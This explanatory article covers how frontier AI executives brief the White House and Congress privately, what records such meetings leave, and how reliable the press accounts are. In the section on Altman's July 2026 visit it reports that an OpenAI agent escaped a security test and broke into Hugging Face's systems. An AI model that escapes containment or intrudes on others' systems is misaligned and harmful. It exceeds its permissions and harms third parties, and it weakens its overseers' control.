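# Voluntary briefings by frontier AI company leaders to the White House and Congress

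## What a voluntary briefing is and what record it leaves

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI met members of Congress, congressional staff and representatives of the Trump administration near Capitol Hill. Chief executive Sam Altman attended, and product chief Kevin Weil was there to give an off-the-record demonstration of capabilities the company planned to introduce by the end of March. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI had never before shown US officials new technology ahead of its release.

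A voluntary briefing is a presentation or demonstration that a company gives officials or legislators without legal compulsion, usually with no public transcript. Frontier AI companies, or labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their leaders have briefed the White House and Congress repeatedly since 2023. Much of what they can report is internal progress, meaning what their unreleased models can do and how much AI speeds up their own research, which officials cannot look up. How much officials should believe these claims depends partly on whether anyone can later establish what the company told them, and that depends largely on the form of the briefing.

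### Five forms

The last row of the table, the public hearing, is not a private briefing at all. It is there for comparison.

| Form | Who attends | Who controls the material | What record survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | An executive and one or a few officials or legislators, with aides | The company, though the official can ask anything | What either side tells reporters; perhaps a calendar entry or visitor log |
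| Invited demonstration | Guests of the company's choosing | The company | Guests' notes, press accounts, the company's own announcements |
| Closed forum | Many legislators, several executives, some critics | The organising legislators set the agenda; each speaker chooses what to claim | A summary from the organisers, participants' recollections |
| Classified staff briefing | Committee staff with security clearance | The company supplies the content; secrecy law limits what staff may repeat | The fact that it took place, and notes the public cannot see |
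| Public hearing | A committee, witnesses, press and public | The committee, through its questions | Transcript, video, written testimony |

Accounts of private meetings tend to come from one side. When Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026 to discuss public ownership of AI companies, Sanders' team told the press that the two had not agreed on the senator's main points, as Fortune (2026) reported. Back in Washington in late July, Altman told reporters that he had discussed OpenAI's next model with lawmakers, but he would not say what the model could do, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. Outsiders cannot tell how much the lawmakers heard about it.

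The best-known closed forum took place on 13 September 2023, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums. VentureBeat listed 22 participants, including Altman, Elon Musk, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and several union leaders. Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another while senators "just listen". The press and public could not attend but were promised a readout afterwards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science adviser, saw a trade-off, because people speak more directly in private but nobody can hold them to what they said. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had already objected in June to earlier closed Senate briefings, arguing that senators should record and publish any risks they had learned of. A forum has one safeguard that a private meeting lacks, since competitors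 and critics in the room may notice if an executive exaggerates.

Classified briefings can go into more detail, but the public learns less about them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on new models with strong hacking abilities. Nearly everything in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* comes from a committee aide and the two companies. The article reports the topics discussed but no claims that either company made about its model. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular engagement with congressional staff. OpenAI said its session was one of several that week, in addition to one at the White House.

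Hearings are rarer than voluntary briefings. Altman's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 was his first on Capitol Hill in two years (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). The testimony is public, so anyone can compare it with what happened next.

### Why officials depend on the companies

The company that developed a new model is often the only source of information about it. When Anthropic briefed the Homeland Security staff, it was withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee aide could not open an account and try them. Companies see test results while a model is still in training and watch their own staff use it, sometimes months before anyone outside does. Few people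 in government have the expertise to judge such results even if they get them, and Congress has fewer than the executive agencies.

But secrecy explains only part of the gap. After a separate briefing on jailbroken models, whose safety rules users have bypassed, Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". Axios reported that he also said most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf". Congressional staff with enough time and skill could have learned that without a company's help.

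What a recipient can do with the information depends on the office:

- **White House offices** can turn it into policy fastest. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies for 30 days' notice of powerful new models, according to Semafor. Late that July Altman came to brief officials on his latest model while the administration was hurrying to finish the voluntary review process for such models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on the draft, as Semafor reported. The company was thus briefing an administration that was still writing the procedure for reviewing its products.
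- **The Commerce Department** can check a claim by running the model. It houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Altman said in July 2026 that the government was testing new models and looking for problems. OpenAI had made changes along the way, which he did not describe, according to Fortune (2026).
- **The Treasury**, whose secretary Altman was also due to see that month, can warn banks about new hacking tools and help them prepare.
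- **National security agencies** and the nuclear weapons laboratories can try a model on problems that the company never sees. They may also become users: OpenAI announced at the January 2025 session that Los Alamos would run one of its models on a supercomputer. A briefing to them can therefore double as a sales call.
- **Members of Congress and their staff** can draft bills and prepare hearings, and committees can issue subpoenas. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said such meetings help to ensure that Congress is "asking the right questions".

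### Three kinds of assertion

Altman said he and the lawmakers he met in July had talked about "our new model" and about what it would take for America "to remain excited about AI". His description combines a product with a political programme, and an official has to separate the two. A briefing may include claims about what a model does now, what is coming, and what policy should follow.

Claims about present ability are the easiest to check, because someone outside the company can run the model. Companies often state these claims as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A company may also report that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government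 scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI put its Astra model at the "critical" level for hacking before releasing it. Once a model is released, officials can compare what they heard earlier with its system card, the document in which the company reports the model's tests and risks.

No one can test an executive's claim about next year's model on the day it is made, but an official can write it down with a date and a definition and check it later. Claims about policy are different because they rest on values and the company's interests as well as on facts. At the 2025 hearing, Altman urged senators not to let ill-considered regulation slow American AI. He could have been right about what OpenAI's models could do and still have been wrong about regulation, so an impressive demonstration should not make his policy advice more credible.

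### Lobbying reports

Federal lobbying law deals almost entirely with the policy claims. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a "lobbying contact" as an oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, a regulation or executive order, a government programme or policy, a contract, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Covered officials, as set out in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, include the president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, senior department officials, and all members of Congress and their staff. On a plain reading, an executive who only tells a senator that the next model will do a junior programmer's job has not made a lobbying contact, but one who also asks for a law that overrides state regulation has.

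The Act then lists nineteen exceptions. Testimony to a committee is exempt, but it leaves a public record anyway. Written information that an official specifically requests is also exempt, and it leaves no public record. A committee aide can email a company for its internal test results and receive ten pages, and no lobbying report has to mention it. The Act also exempts communications that cannot be reported without disclosing legally protected information, an exception that may cover parts of a classified briefing.

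Another limit is that a "lobbyist" must make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. For a full-time employee, that is about thirteen working days a quarter, including preparation and background research for the contacts. A chief executive who flies in for two days of meetings will usually stay well below this threshold. The company's in-house lobbyists, who may well arrange and attend those meetings, will usually meet it.

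The quarterly reports such lobbyists file contain little detail. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the yearly audit by the Government Accountability Office, lists the contents as the client, the lobbyists' names, codes for the general issue areas, the chambers of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and the money involved. The statute, in the copy on Justia, also requires specific issues, with bill numbers where practicable. Neither list includes the official's name, the date of the meeting or what the lobbyist said, so a report can show that OpenAI's lobbyists lobbied the Senate on AI legislation in a given quarter, but it can't identify a particular meeting.

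From a sample of 101 quarterly reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists had documents to confirm all the federal agencies named in 81% of the reports that named any. The law does not require lobbyists to keep such documents, or GAO to determine whether the reports covered all the lobbying that took place. The audit is therefore decent evidence that reported contacts happened, but it can't show whether others went unreported.

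### Visitor logs and presidential papers

A White House visitor log can show the name and date that a lobbying report leaves out. The Biden administration published its logs monthly. The second Trump administration told the Washington Examiner that it would not publish its logs (*Trump White House will not release visitor logs*, 2025), and no law requires it to. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public cannot see the logs until five years after a president leaves office, which for the current term is January 2034. Even a published log would omit any session that a company holds in rented rooms or on Capitol Hill.

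The wait may be longer, because in the spring of 2026 the Justice Department moved to invalidate the Act, under which every president since 1978 had kept his papers for the public. *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that a White House spokeswoman called the Act unconstitutional and that a district judge ruled against the administration. American Oversight, a watchdog group that is a plaintiff in the case, says a court order in May required the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply fully with the Act. The appeals court heard the case on 16 October, and its judges pressed the government's lawyer hard on the limits of the president's authority over his papers (Foretek, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, 2026). If the administration wins, a president could decide whether to keep the notes of a briefing.

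### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, but it does not cover most recipients of these briefings. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Barczewski 2024), explains that Congress is not an "agency" under the Act, so people cannot use it to obtain a senator's or committee's notes. Even a congressional document in an agency's files can fall outside the Act if Congress clearly showed that it meant to keep control of it. Courts have also excluded the president's immediate personal staff, units whose only function is to advise him, and the National Security Council.

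The Office of Science and Technology Policy accepts public requests for its records, according to a guide by the National Archives (2014), as do ordinary departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. A conversation between Altman and the president's science office can therefore leave a record that the public may request, while the same conversation with the White House chief of staff would not. The public may request a cabinet secretary's calendar only if it counts as an agency record rather than a personal one.

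Even where the Act applies, its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold "commercial or financial information" that is confidential. From 1974 the leading test was whether disclosure would impair the government's ability to obtain such information or cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 1992 an appeals court relaxed the test for information a company had provided voluntarily, allowing agencies to withhold it if the company did not customarily publish it. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the harm test. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies that this assurance can be implicit, for instance in a long practice of protecting similar material. Slides about an unreleased model would very probably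 qualify.

The exemption allows agencies to withhold material but does not require them to. Under Justice Department guidance, material loses its confidentiality if the agency tells the company beforehand that it intends to publish what it receives. An official could give that notice to put a company's capability claims on the record, but the company has no duty to brief anyone and might share less or cancel the meeting.

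## Reported briefings from 2023 to 2026

Most official papers will stay closed to the public for years, so accounts of these briefings come from journalists and the people who chose to talk to them. The table lists the main briefings in chronological order.

| Date | Speakers and audience | What they showed or discussed | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2023 | Chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic; Vice President Harris | Public concerns about AI | Press reports |
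| 15 May 2023 | Altman; about 60 House members | ChatGPT, live | Named legislators, one anonymous guest |
| 13 September 2023 | About two dozen executives, advocates and critics; senators | Risks, open models, licensing | Organisers, named and anonymous guests |
| Summer 2024 | OpenAI; national security officials | The unreleased "Strawberry" model | One anonymous source |
| 12 September 2024 | Altman and other executives; White House officials | Workforce, permits, cooperation with government | The press secretary |
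| 30 January 2025 | Altman and Weil; officials, legislators, policy researchers | Deep Research, a tool that writes reports | Journalists and guests in the room |
| April 2026 | OpenAI; about 50 federal cybersecurity staff | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Unnamed sources, remarks by two OpenAI executives |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic; members of the House Homeland Security Committee | Mythos Preview looking for software flaws | Two anonymous sources |
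| 29 July 2026 | Altman; senators, with White House meetings planned the same week | OpenAI's next models and a break-in by its agents | Altman's remarks to reporters, senators' spokespeople |

### Spring 2023

Altman began meeting lawmakers in Washington in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to unnamed sources in Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), he was trying to prevent misconceptions about the chatbot and explained both its uses and its limitations.

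Sam Altman returned in early May for a White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris and the chief executives of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. On the same trip he talked to Schumer about regulation and China's AI development, according to News Sniffer's copy of the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) attributed the White House meeting to public worry about misleading content, copyright and lost jobs, but later readers can't use it to check what any of the executives claimed about their next model.

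The dinner on Monday 15 May was reported in much more detail. The week before, Goba (2023) had reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* that Speaker Kevin McCarthy wanted House members to learn about AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted Altman and about 60 of their colleagues at the Capitol. Altman asked ChatGPT to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu and then a speech. Johnson told CNBC (2023) that the demonstrations "amazed a lot of members". Lieu said Altman had held their attention for close to two hours, while the Times put it at two and a half. An unnamed guest told CNN, whose report KTVZ carried, that members were "riveted".

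Two hosts from opposing parties described the evening on the record, and about half a dozen members talked to CNBC. They were pleased with it. The product was public, so anyone who doubted the demonstration could try the same request. But a post office bill is among the easiest to write, because it is short and nearly identical every time. Members saw the chatbot imitate a form they knew well, but learned little about whether it could get the substance of a complicated bill right.

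Altman testified publicly to a Senate subcommittee the day after the dinner. He agreed that AI could manipulate and deceive people on a large scale and said it might "entirely automate away some jobs". One senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules for his own industry. The welcome he received, including the private dinner, worried some AI experts, according to a CNBC story carried by Newsio (2023).

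As Speaker, Johnson met Altman again, this time in private. He told reporters that they had a "very thoughtful discussion" about how Congress should approach AI and agreed on both its potential and its dangers. The Observer-Reporter noted that Altman would not go into specifics. Johnson's summary is the only account of this meeting, whereas the sixty guests at the earlier dinner left several overlapping accounts, down to the menu.

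### The Senate forum

Schumer had already arranged classified briefings on AI for senators that summer, and he planned nine forums, starting on 13 September. He invited all 100 senators to the first, and more than 60 came. Each of the 22 guests had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, which was hardly enough time to present test results. Schumer and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, then led a discussion.

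Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reconstructed the discussion from participants' accounts. Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta brought up the choice between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licensing schemes that some other companies favoured. Schumer said that "every single person raised their hands" when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, a question too broad to commit anyone to a particular policy.

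The same reporters had published a first account earlier that day, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien 2023). It took most of these details from one attendee, who asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. The attendee also said there appeared to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems, a point the reporters left out of their evening version. Of everything reported from the forum, this point bears most directly on whether officials could trust the companies' claims, but it rests on one person's impression.

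Senators from both parties criticised the format of Schumer's AI forum. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, said tech billionaires who wanted to lobby for rules to protect their near-monopolies could do it "out in public, not behind closed doors". She told the *Washington Examiner* that Congress already had a way to hear from executives (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). At a hearing, senators can ask tough questions, and some witnesses testify under oath. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He dismissed the labour and civil rights guests as a way of making the list look better.

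Schumer argued that the forum might produce some broad consensus by having people with different points of view talk to one another while senators listened. Rounds argued that the guests "compete with one another" and that they disagreed about what to do. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped organise the forum, challenged the critics to name anyone missing from the list. Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who rarely agree, both thought it reasonable to hear the executives out. The day before the forum, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held a public hearing with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whom he had met privately beforehand.

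Warren's argument was stronger on factual claims, because a transcript lets anyone go back to a statement a year later. Rounds had a point too, since competitors do contradict one another, as Krishna's dissent on licensing shows. But the reported disagreements were about policy. No executive is reported to have challenged another's description of what his models could do, and perhaps none of them described an unreleased model.

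The academic Deborah Raji, who had spoken about harms AI was already causing, thought the organisers had taken care to make the conversation "as balanced as it could be". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, did not attend. She estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

### Strawberry

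The 2024 case is closer to a briefing on internal progress, but the evidence for it is thinner. That August, The Information's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds* reported that OpenAI had demonstrated an unreleased reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, to American national security officials during the summer. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. The article cites one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. It does not report which agencies took part, what problems the model solved for them or what OpenAI said about its limits.

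Other outlets repeated the story without adding a second source. In *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, McKay connected the demonstration with OpenAI's agreement that month to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. The timing makes a connection plausible, but a demonstration differs from early access because in a demonstration the company chooses the problems.

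The Strawberry report also conflicts with a January 2025 Axios report that OpenAI had never before shown US officials new technology ahead of its release. If The Information's source was right, OpenAI had done so about half a year earlier. Axios may have meant only events for a wider audience, or whoever supplied the claim may not have known about the earlier meetings. Outsiders have no official record to settle the matter.

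OpenAI released Strawberry under the name o1 in the second week of September 2024. On Thursday the 12th, Altman was at the White House with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said that the participants had discussed public-private collaboration, the workforce and the industry's permitting needs, according to The Washington Times (2024). Most of these meetings have no official account like hers, but it contains no claim about any model. Altman probably mentioned o1, since it was OpenAI's biggest launch of the year and came out that week, but this is a guess.

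OpenAI's public statements that week are easier to establish. The company said its next update to the model performed "similarly to Ph.D. students" on hard benchmark tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, objected to companies describing their systems as "thinking" and called such talk "cheap snake oil". A much bigger version of the comparison with doctoral students appeared four months later.

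### The session of 30 January 2025

The weekend before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Axios disclosed that OpenAI's Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for government officials on 30 January. Axios' *Coming soon* also reported that AI developers expected a top company, "possibly OpenAI", to announce a breakthrough within weeks that would produce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses other software along the way.

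Axios did not explicitly say that Altman would show officials a super-agent, though readers could easily conclude that he would. Unnamed sources in government and at leading AI companies told it that progress in recent months had exceeded projections. Several OpenAI employees had been telling friends that they were "jazzed and spooked". Axios also asked readers to imagine a user requesting new payment software and getting a working product that the agent had designed and tested, but it cited no source for this example.

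The September claim had also become broader by January. OpenAI had originally compared its model with doctoral students on benchmark tasks, which are test questions with known answers. The later comparison was with a Ph.D.-level professional handling messy, many-sided real-world work. A model can do very well on benchmarks but very badly at such work, since a long project involves finding the right question, keeping track of what has been done and noticing one's own mistakes.

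The Axios article also warned that investors have reason to exaggerate small advances, and that models still made things up, which matters more when they act on their own. It quoted Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, who had complained about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January, ten days before the briefing, Altman posted that the hype was "out of control again" and denied that OpenAI was about to deploy artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported the post as an answer to viral rumours. By Axios' account, however, the company's employees were feeding the excitement in private.

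Days before Donald Trump's inauguration, Sam Altman spent 25 minutes on the phone with him, preparing an announcement about AI infrastructure. Altman appealed to what The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Sidestepped Elon Musk to Win Over Donald Trump* called Trump's "love of a big story".

Then DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, unsettled Washington and the stock market with a model that seemed to match leading American ones at far lower cost. A few days later, OpenAI's guests gathered in a rented office near Capitol Hill. A reporter there saw Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Rounds and Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser. Policy researchers also attended, including Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had reported that OpenAI would show a new technology to "D.C. power players" that day. Axios' follow-up, *Altman gives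 AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025), included a photograph of Altman and Weil supplied by OpenAI.

Weil demonstrated Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, reads what it finds, uses that to search again and writes a report with citations. According to a New York Times story carried by the Deccan Herald, he asked it for a report on Albert Einstein to help an imaginary Senate staff member prepare for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool summarised Einstein's background and personality and drafted five questions for a senator to ask him.

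As with the post office bill, OpenAI chose a task from its audience's own work. OpenAI said the tool could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. Neither weakness was likely to show in research on Einstein, because so much has been written about him. A little-known nominee with a few contradictory press clippings would have tested both. The Times story does not make clear whether the officials heard about these limits on the Thursday or could only read about them after the public launch on Sunday.

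Weil also made the only numerical claim to come out of the session. He said Deep Research could handle complex research that would take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days", the Deccan Herald reported. The tool itself needed five to 30 minutes. The claim is much better evidence than anything from the 2023 meetings because it has a date, a named speaker and a product that anyone could buy three days later for $200 a month. But Weil gave no success rate, which an official would need to check the claim. Counting eight-hour working days, the top of his range is 480 times the bottom, and his sentence would be true even if the tool usually managed half-hour tasks and only once produced something that might have taken a month. Time horizons are stated with a success rate to avoid this ambiguity.

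The guests asked about DeepSeek, and whether OpenAI really needed so much computing power if a Chinese company could build AI cheaply. Altman insisted that staying ahead still required expensive infrastructure. He said the competition was serious and that "democratic values" should win it. Nobody in the room disagreed. His answer may have been correct, but it was an argument about investment, and the Einstein report had no bearing on it.

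Cass was the session's harshest critic. On his Substack, he described two hours of "dog-and-pony show" in which Altman's team said some form of "excited" what felt like several hundred times. He called the technology "wholly unimpressive" and wrote that other labs seemed to have demonstrated it already. He accepted that OpenAI's people were great engineers, perhaps geniuses, but saw no reason to think they had useful ideas about labour markets, education or government.

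Cass was at least partly right about the technology. The Washington Times (2025) pointed out that Google had introduced its own research agent, also called "deep research", in December. OpenAI's version had the same purpose but might still have been much better. Cass was also not a neutral judge. In an essay for American Compass, he called himself "deeply underwhelmed" by AI in general, though he admitted that it was not his area of expertise and that the best models showed extraordinary mathematical reasoning. His verdict is good evidence that the demonstration failed to win over a sceptic, but weaker evidence about what the tool could do.

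The research assistant OpenAI demonstrated fell well short of the agent described in advance, which would build and deliver payment software. But the term "super-agents" came from Axios and its sources, and no account has Altman or Weil using it in front of officials. OpenAI had put the demonstration off the record, yet the Times quoted Weil at length. OpenAI may have lifted the restriction when it released the product on Sunday. If so, the public knows about the Deep Research demonstration only because OpenAI was about to sell the product, and anything else it showed that Thursday would have stayed private.

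### Hacking models, spring 2026

By the spring of 2026, the briefings had narrowed to federal agencies' questions about whether to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, treat them as threats, or both.

OpenAI held its event on a Tuesday in April, a week after it began giving vetted customers access to its model. About 50 people came from across the government, including the national security agencies. Most of them managed day-to-day cybersecurity, so they were better able than cabinet secretaries or senators to spot a rigged or trivial example. Nobody has published what they thought of the event.

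Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes an event that was as much a product launch as a warning, and focuses mostly on access. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the guests that its approach would let smaller organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, who runs the company's national security policy, hoped to work with departments on their most important uses and to share intelligence about threats. Government applicants would go through the same vetting as commercial customers. That week OpenAI was also starting to brief members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to vet them and sign them up.

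The classified sessions for House Homeland Security staff followed within days. A committee aide told Axios that they also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic returned on 13 May to brief the committee's members and demonstrate Mythos live. Logan Graham, from the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy, led the session, according to The Hill, as cited in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

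An anonymous committee aide who attended said that members could see how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Little else has been reported about the demonstration. It is not known whether Mythos worked on real software or a prepared exercise, or whether the flaws were new. A layman watching a live demonstration may not be able to tell the difference. An expert would also want to know how often the model had failed in rehearsal.

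The aide still concluded that what the committee had seen "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced US models to federal agencies, so that they could fix flaws before adversaries exploited them. That conclusion favored Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Members asked whether the label was keeping Mythos away from other agencies, including CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The aide may well have been right about the urgency, but the only detailed description of the demonstration comes from this aide, who was also arguing for a policy.

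The same words appear in both CyberScoop and GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, so the two articles count as one source for the demonstration. In both articles, a second person called the meeting "productive" and talked mainly about China, chips and computing power. The aide also told GovExec that this was one of the first live demonstrations for Congress. That may be true of Mythos demonstrations, but House members had watched Altman type into ChatGPT three years earlier.

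Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, did not attend. Andy Ogles, who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, were also absent. Ramirez's staff planned to brief her afterwards. Ogles planned a hearing on Mythos, and committee Democrats asked Anthropic for a classified briefing of their own.

General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, briefed Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on Mythos. Warner gave no details of the briefing. The NSA was reportedly already using the model, so Rudd could draw on his staff's experience with it. Unlike a company leader, he wasn't selling the model, though he had his own interest in it as the head of an agency that wanted to use it.

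### Altman's visits in the summer of 2026

Altman returned to Washington in early June and asked Congress to fund government AI testing but not to require approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup*, Krietzberg (2026) wrote that Altman was there "as usual" to hype the industry's safety policies and the pace of progress, with the subtext that Washington should not overregulate his company.

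The July visit received more advance publicity. On July 22, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week. Four days later, The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), citing Axios, reported that he would present a model that had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI had published the result in May, and outside mathematicians had verified it. Altman would also promote teams of agents that carry out business tasks together, and a new measure of AI's value that he called "knowledge per dollar". By OpenAI's count, its legal, finance and recruiting departments already did more than 85% of their AI work through agents.

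These claims vary widely in quality. Any competent mathematician can check a proof, whoever announces it. The 85% is a share of the departments' AI work, so it does not measure how much they use AI. "Knowledge per dollar" has no accepted unit, and a company preparing to go public could use it to attract investors.

OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July or shortly before that one of its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno on Wednesday 29 July, and Warner was also expecting him. He told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus of that day's meetings, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. When a reporter in a corridor asked whether OpenAI's systems might have hacked anyone else, Altman said,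 "I mean there could be, yeah." The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports that when the reporter then asked whether the company was looking into it, he said "Thank you" and walked on. It is unknown whether he had told the senators as much in private.

News outlets also described Altman's position on slowing AI differently. Asked whether he would raise it with the administration, Altman said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but that they had talked about the need to "pace it" as models became more capable. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition in which more than 1,200 frontier lab employees asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI if it began to escape human control. Axios'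 *AI's manifesto war* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he was trying to occupy both sides of the debate. The Next Web had expected him to push for quick approval of his new model.

A person could hold all of these views at once, for example by wanting a quick decision on this model and restraints on a later one. But "pacing" development and legislating to slow it are different commitments, and these accounts describe public, recorded remarks made on the same day. An account of a closed meeting based on one guest's memory would probably contain larger errors.

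There is no comparable account of what Altman then showed the White House. His critics didn't know what he said in his closed-door meetings either. An opinion piece in Common Dreams attacked the meetings and argued that the fight over AI policy was not over, "despite what Altman may have told legislators".

### What the press record can show

Press reports are good evidence that these briefings happened, of roughly who attended, and of which product the company showed. They are also decent evidence of how the guests felt, though a guest being "riveted" or "amazed" doesn't show what the model could do. They are a poor record of what the companies claimed. Of the nine briefings in the table, only the one in January 2025 has a quoted, numerical claim about what a new system could do, and Weil worded it so loosely that almost any outcome would fit it.

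The most detailed descriptions tend to appear before a briefing, as they did with the super-agents in January 2025 and the White House presentation in July 2026. These advance stories come from people who know the plans and want others to look forward to the event or worry about it. The stories are evidence of those aims, but it would be a mistake to cite them as the content of the briefing. In the January case, doing so would attribute to Altman a claim that no witness heard him make.

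People who describe the briefings afterwards also have motives. Lieu and Johnson were describing their own party, the Homeland Security aide wanted agencies to have the models, and Cass had doubted the technology before he attended. A motive doesn't make an account false, and the Deep Research session is the easiest to judge because people with conflicting motives described it. Only one witness described the Strawberry demonstration, and nobody outside The Information can assess that person's motives.

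The reported briefings are also not a representative sample. Judging by how often OpenAI and Anthropic say they brief Congress, most such meetings are never reported in the press, and the dull ones are the least likely to be. If companies often tell officials that progress is slower than expected, or that a model has disappointed them, few of those conversations would appear here. Altman took part in six of the nine briefings in the table, while Google DeepMind's leadership took part in none. These reports are therefore a better guide to how OpenAI presents itself in Washington than to what frontier companies as a group tell the government.

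## Economic models of why a company would overstate or understate

Even an official who attended a briefing has to judge a company's claim partly by what the company stood to gain from it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with corporate managers and investors in mind. Their models help explain which statements deserve belief when the listener knows the speaker's interests, and why even a true statement can fail to convince. An official can't use them to determine whether a particular executive is lying.

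### What a company could gain

Companies know more about their models than officials do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this gap would remain even if researchers understood AI perfectly. The gap matters mainly because companies and officials may want different things. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a company's incentives may diverge from those of its home state. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from the same concern about commercial incentives and national security.

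The table lists possible motives. Establishing which ones companies act on takes other evidence, such as lobbying records.

| What the company wants | A claim that helps | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Our systems are improving fast | Investors pay for expected growth, and they hear about impressed officials |
| Government contracts | Our systems are ready for serious work | Agencies prefer the supplier that seems furthest ahead |
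| Chips and electric power | The next system needs far more of both and will repay it | Officials influence permits, grid connections and export rules |
| Rules that favour large companies | AI could be dangerous in careless hands | Licences and compulsory tests weigh more heavily on small rivals |
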